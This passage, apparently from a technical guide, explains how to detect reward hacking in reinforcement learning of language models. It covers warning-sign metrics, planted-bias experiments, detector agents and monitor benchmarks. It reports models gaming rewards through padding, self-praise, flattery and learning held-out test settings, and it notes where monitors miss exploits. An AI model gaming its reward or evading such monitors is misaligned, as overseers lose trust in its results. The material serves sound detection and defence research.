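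Finding high-scoring nonsense by swapping tokens doesn't show that ordinary training will find it, because training doesn't swap tokens and a model is very unlikely to produce such strings by itself. A quick search that better reflects training is to draw a few hundred outputs per prompt from the model before training and read those with the highest scores.

### A short training run

The next stage is to train briefly on the real reward, including some hard prompts, and read what the model writes. If an exploit appears in 5% of outputs, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one example 95% of the time. If it appears in 1%, the same chance of seeing it requires a sample of about 300.

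Reading the highest-scoring outputs can reveal an exploit sooner. Among outputs with a reward above 0.85, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) counted 303 exploits and 2 genuine outputs in a coding task, 109 and 10 in a test of length bias, and 74 and 32 in a test of flattery. The rewards of the two groups overlapped heavily, so the reward alone could not separate them.

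A short run that shows no exploits is only weak evidence of safety, because an exploit may take hundreds of steps to appear. Verma recommends saving every output in full, with the score for each part of the reward and markers for suspicious behaviour. If an exploit turns up later, the designer can search the saved outputs to find where it began, without repeating the run.

### Warning signs in the full run

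| Measurement | Change to look for | Possible exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of outputs | Steady growth or shrinkage as the reward rises | Padding, or omitting anything that might be wrong |
| Number of items, steps or tool calls | Growth towards the limit, or a fall to one or none | Listing everything, or only the surest item |
| Share of prompts answered | A fall, or more refusals and unfinished outputs | Avoiding wrong answers |
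| Each part of the reward | A bonus rises while the main part stalls | Collecting the bonus without doing the task |
| A held-out measure of a different form | It levels off or falls as the reward rises | Any exploit that the measure doesn't also reward |

When VLM-R1's model began drawing boxes for objects that weren't in the image, the visible sign was that its outputs grew longer. But outputs can also grow longer because a model is reasoning more carefully, so a change in any of these measurements is a reason to read the outputs, not proof of an exploit.

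The answer rate can help explain why an agent's accuracy is low. The small search agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained on exact match had the worst overall accuracy, and the main reason seems to be that they often failed to finish. They didn't finish 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for agents trained on F1 and 5.0% for those trained on F1 with a floor. Among attempts that ended with an answer after two searches, the exact-match agents were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with a floor. The comparison of finished attempts is only a rough guide, because each agent finished a different set of questions.

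Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, show how far a reward and a separate measure can diverge. When they rewarded a model only for the format of its answers to questions about charts, the reward rose 4.7-fold but accuracy only 1.1-fold. In another task, a model had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, under a reward that strongly favoured refusing. After reinforcement learning, the reward was higher, but a much larger model acting as judge rated the smallest model's answers almost a point lower than before on a scale from 0 to 10, and classed 42.6% of them as exploits.

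Yao and colleagues also propose a measure called the newly rewarded failure rate. It takes only the prompts on which the trained model's output earns more than the starting model's, then measures the share of those outputs that are exploits. Suppose the reward rose on 60 of 100 prompts, and 30 of those outputs are exploits, along with 6 of the other 40. The newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, while exploits make up 36% of all outputs, so the reward gains are concentrated where the model is cheating. They interpret such a difference as proof that training created new failures. That goes a little too far, because the starting model's output may have had the same fault and merely earned less for it. (The exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap from the section on rubrics serve a similar purpose.)

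A held-out test loses its value if the model can learn what it contains. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examined language models that improve programs through repeated search and selection. Three of its 12 task descriptions disclosed the settings of the held-out test, and each time at least one model learned them. The held-out test must also measure what the reward is meant to improve. In eight of the nine cases that the paper grades A, the program gave correct answers on the held-out settings but ran slower than the search's starting program, so it would have passed a test of correctness alone.

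### Comparing runs with different rewards

As the runs with a format floor showed, rewards from different formulas are not comparable, because each reward depends on the formula as well as the outputs. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are exactly right, 30 have an F1 of 0.5, 40 are wrong but well formed, and 10 are malformed.

| Reward | The 100 answers | If the 10 malformed answers become well formed but wrong | If 10 half-right answers become exactly right |
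|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| F1 with a floor of 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The three scores in the first column are for the same answers. Comparing gains instead of levels doesn't help, because the same improvement, shown in the last column, raises the exact-match score twice as much as it raises either form of F1, and better formatting raises only the reward with the floor. A fair comparison scores the saved outputs of every run with one measure, preferably one that no run used as a reward.

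### Planting a bias to see when a model finds it

Nobody knows exactly when a real exploit began, so it is hard to tell which warning signs come early enough. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the test environment behind the experiments with planted features, so that the starting point would be known. The model trains on the judge's score plus the bonus for the planted feature, and the researchers track the two parts separately. They date the exploit from the first step at which the bonus has clearly raised the average reward and the feature is common among the top-scoring outputs. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 combinations of thresholds and use the most frequent result.

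Wang and colleagues distinguish how discoverable a bias is, meaning how soon the exploit begins, from how exploitable it is, meaning how fast the reward grows afterwards. The two seem to have different causes. Exploitability was related to how hard the feature was to produce, and discoverability to whether the feature already accompanied good answers. The team measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any exploit had begun, by dividing the odds of the feature among good answers by its odds among the rest. A ratio above 1 means that good answers are more likely than the rest to have the feature.

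| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which the exploit began |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions: certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions: set layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health: phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health: certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the exploit began earlier when the ratio was higher, likely because training on good answers also reinforces the other features those answers have. Six runs is a small sample, and the table leaves out the two in which no exploit appeared, but the ratio is easy to calculate for any feature that a designer suspects of raising the judge's scores.

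The bias toward self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model trained with that bias scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the untrained model. The self-praising model from the instruction task also did worse on a separate test of following instructions, scoring 23.7 instead of 33.3. Yet it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, above the 8.5 of the model trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same features. A held-out test scored by one language model can therefore hide an exploit of the language model used as the judge in training.

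### Automatic detection

Researchers can also use CHERRL to test detectors, because they know the step at which the exploit began. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log, including the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what the exploit is, and measures how common it is at different steps to narrow down when it began.

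The agent detected the exploit in all six runs, was off by 20 steps on average, and cost about 5 cents per run. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also detected all six, but its average error was 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. A simpler monitor examined three outputs at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. It missed all three exploits in the health task, and showing it the scores didn't help. A friendly closing phrase looks suspicious only when nearly every answer ends with it.

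Anyone checking a run by hand can use the same approach. Comparing only the first and last outputs isn't enough. In an early trial with another model, the agent did this and dated an exploit to step 631 when it had begun at step 116. The results probably overstate the agent's performance somewhat, because each run had only one planted bias and most of the features were easy to see in the text. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm, since every run contained an exploit.

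*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested detectors on a much wider range of cheating. It combined eleven public datasets, and six language models judged 5,021 examples from six of those datasets, each with a prompt and either an honest or an exploiting response. AUROC, which here measures how well a detector separates exploits from honest responses, ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

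The overall figure does not show that the strongest models were less accurate on long records of agents using tools, the case that matters most for AI agents. Two of the six sources, MALT and TRACE, consist of such records. Among the models that judged all six sources, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four, mainly because they missed more exploits. GPT-5 Nano was 9.4 points more accurate on these two. Quan and colleagues caution that these records also differ from the others in length, kinds of cheating and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause.

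Even a good detector produces many false alarms when exploits are rare. The lowest false-positive rate among the six models was 2.2%. If 1% of outputs are exploits and the detector catches every one, only about 31% of its alarms will be correct. That accuracy may be acceptable if somebody reads the flagged outputs, but it is too low for deducting points automatically.

Training a detector on known exploits doesn't guarantee that it will recognize new ones. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. AUROC improved on five of the six held-out sources, in one case from 0.745 to 0.984, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other.

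### What these tests can miss

A degenerate-output test covers only the exploits that somebody thought of. Adding every exploit found later, whether by search, in a trial run or from a warning sign, makes the test more useful for the next version of the rule. But a model can still find a new exploit, so a rule that passes the test needs monitoring during training.

Tampering needs protection outside the formula, so the program that checks a model's work has to run where the model cannot change it.
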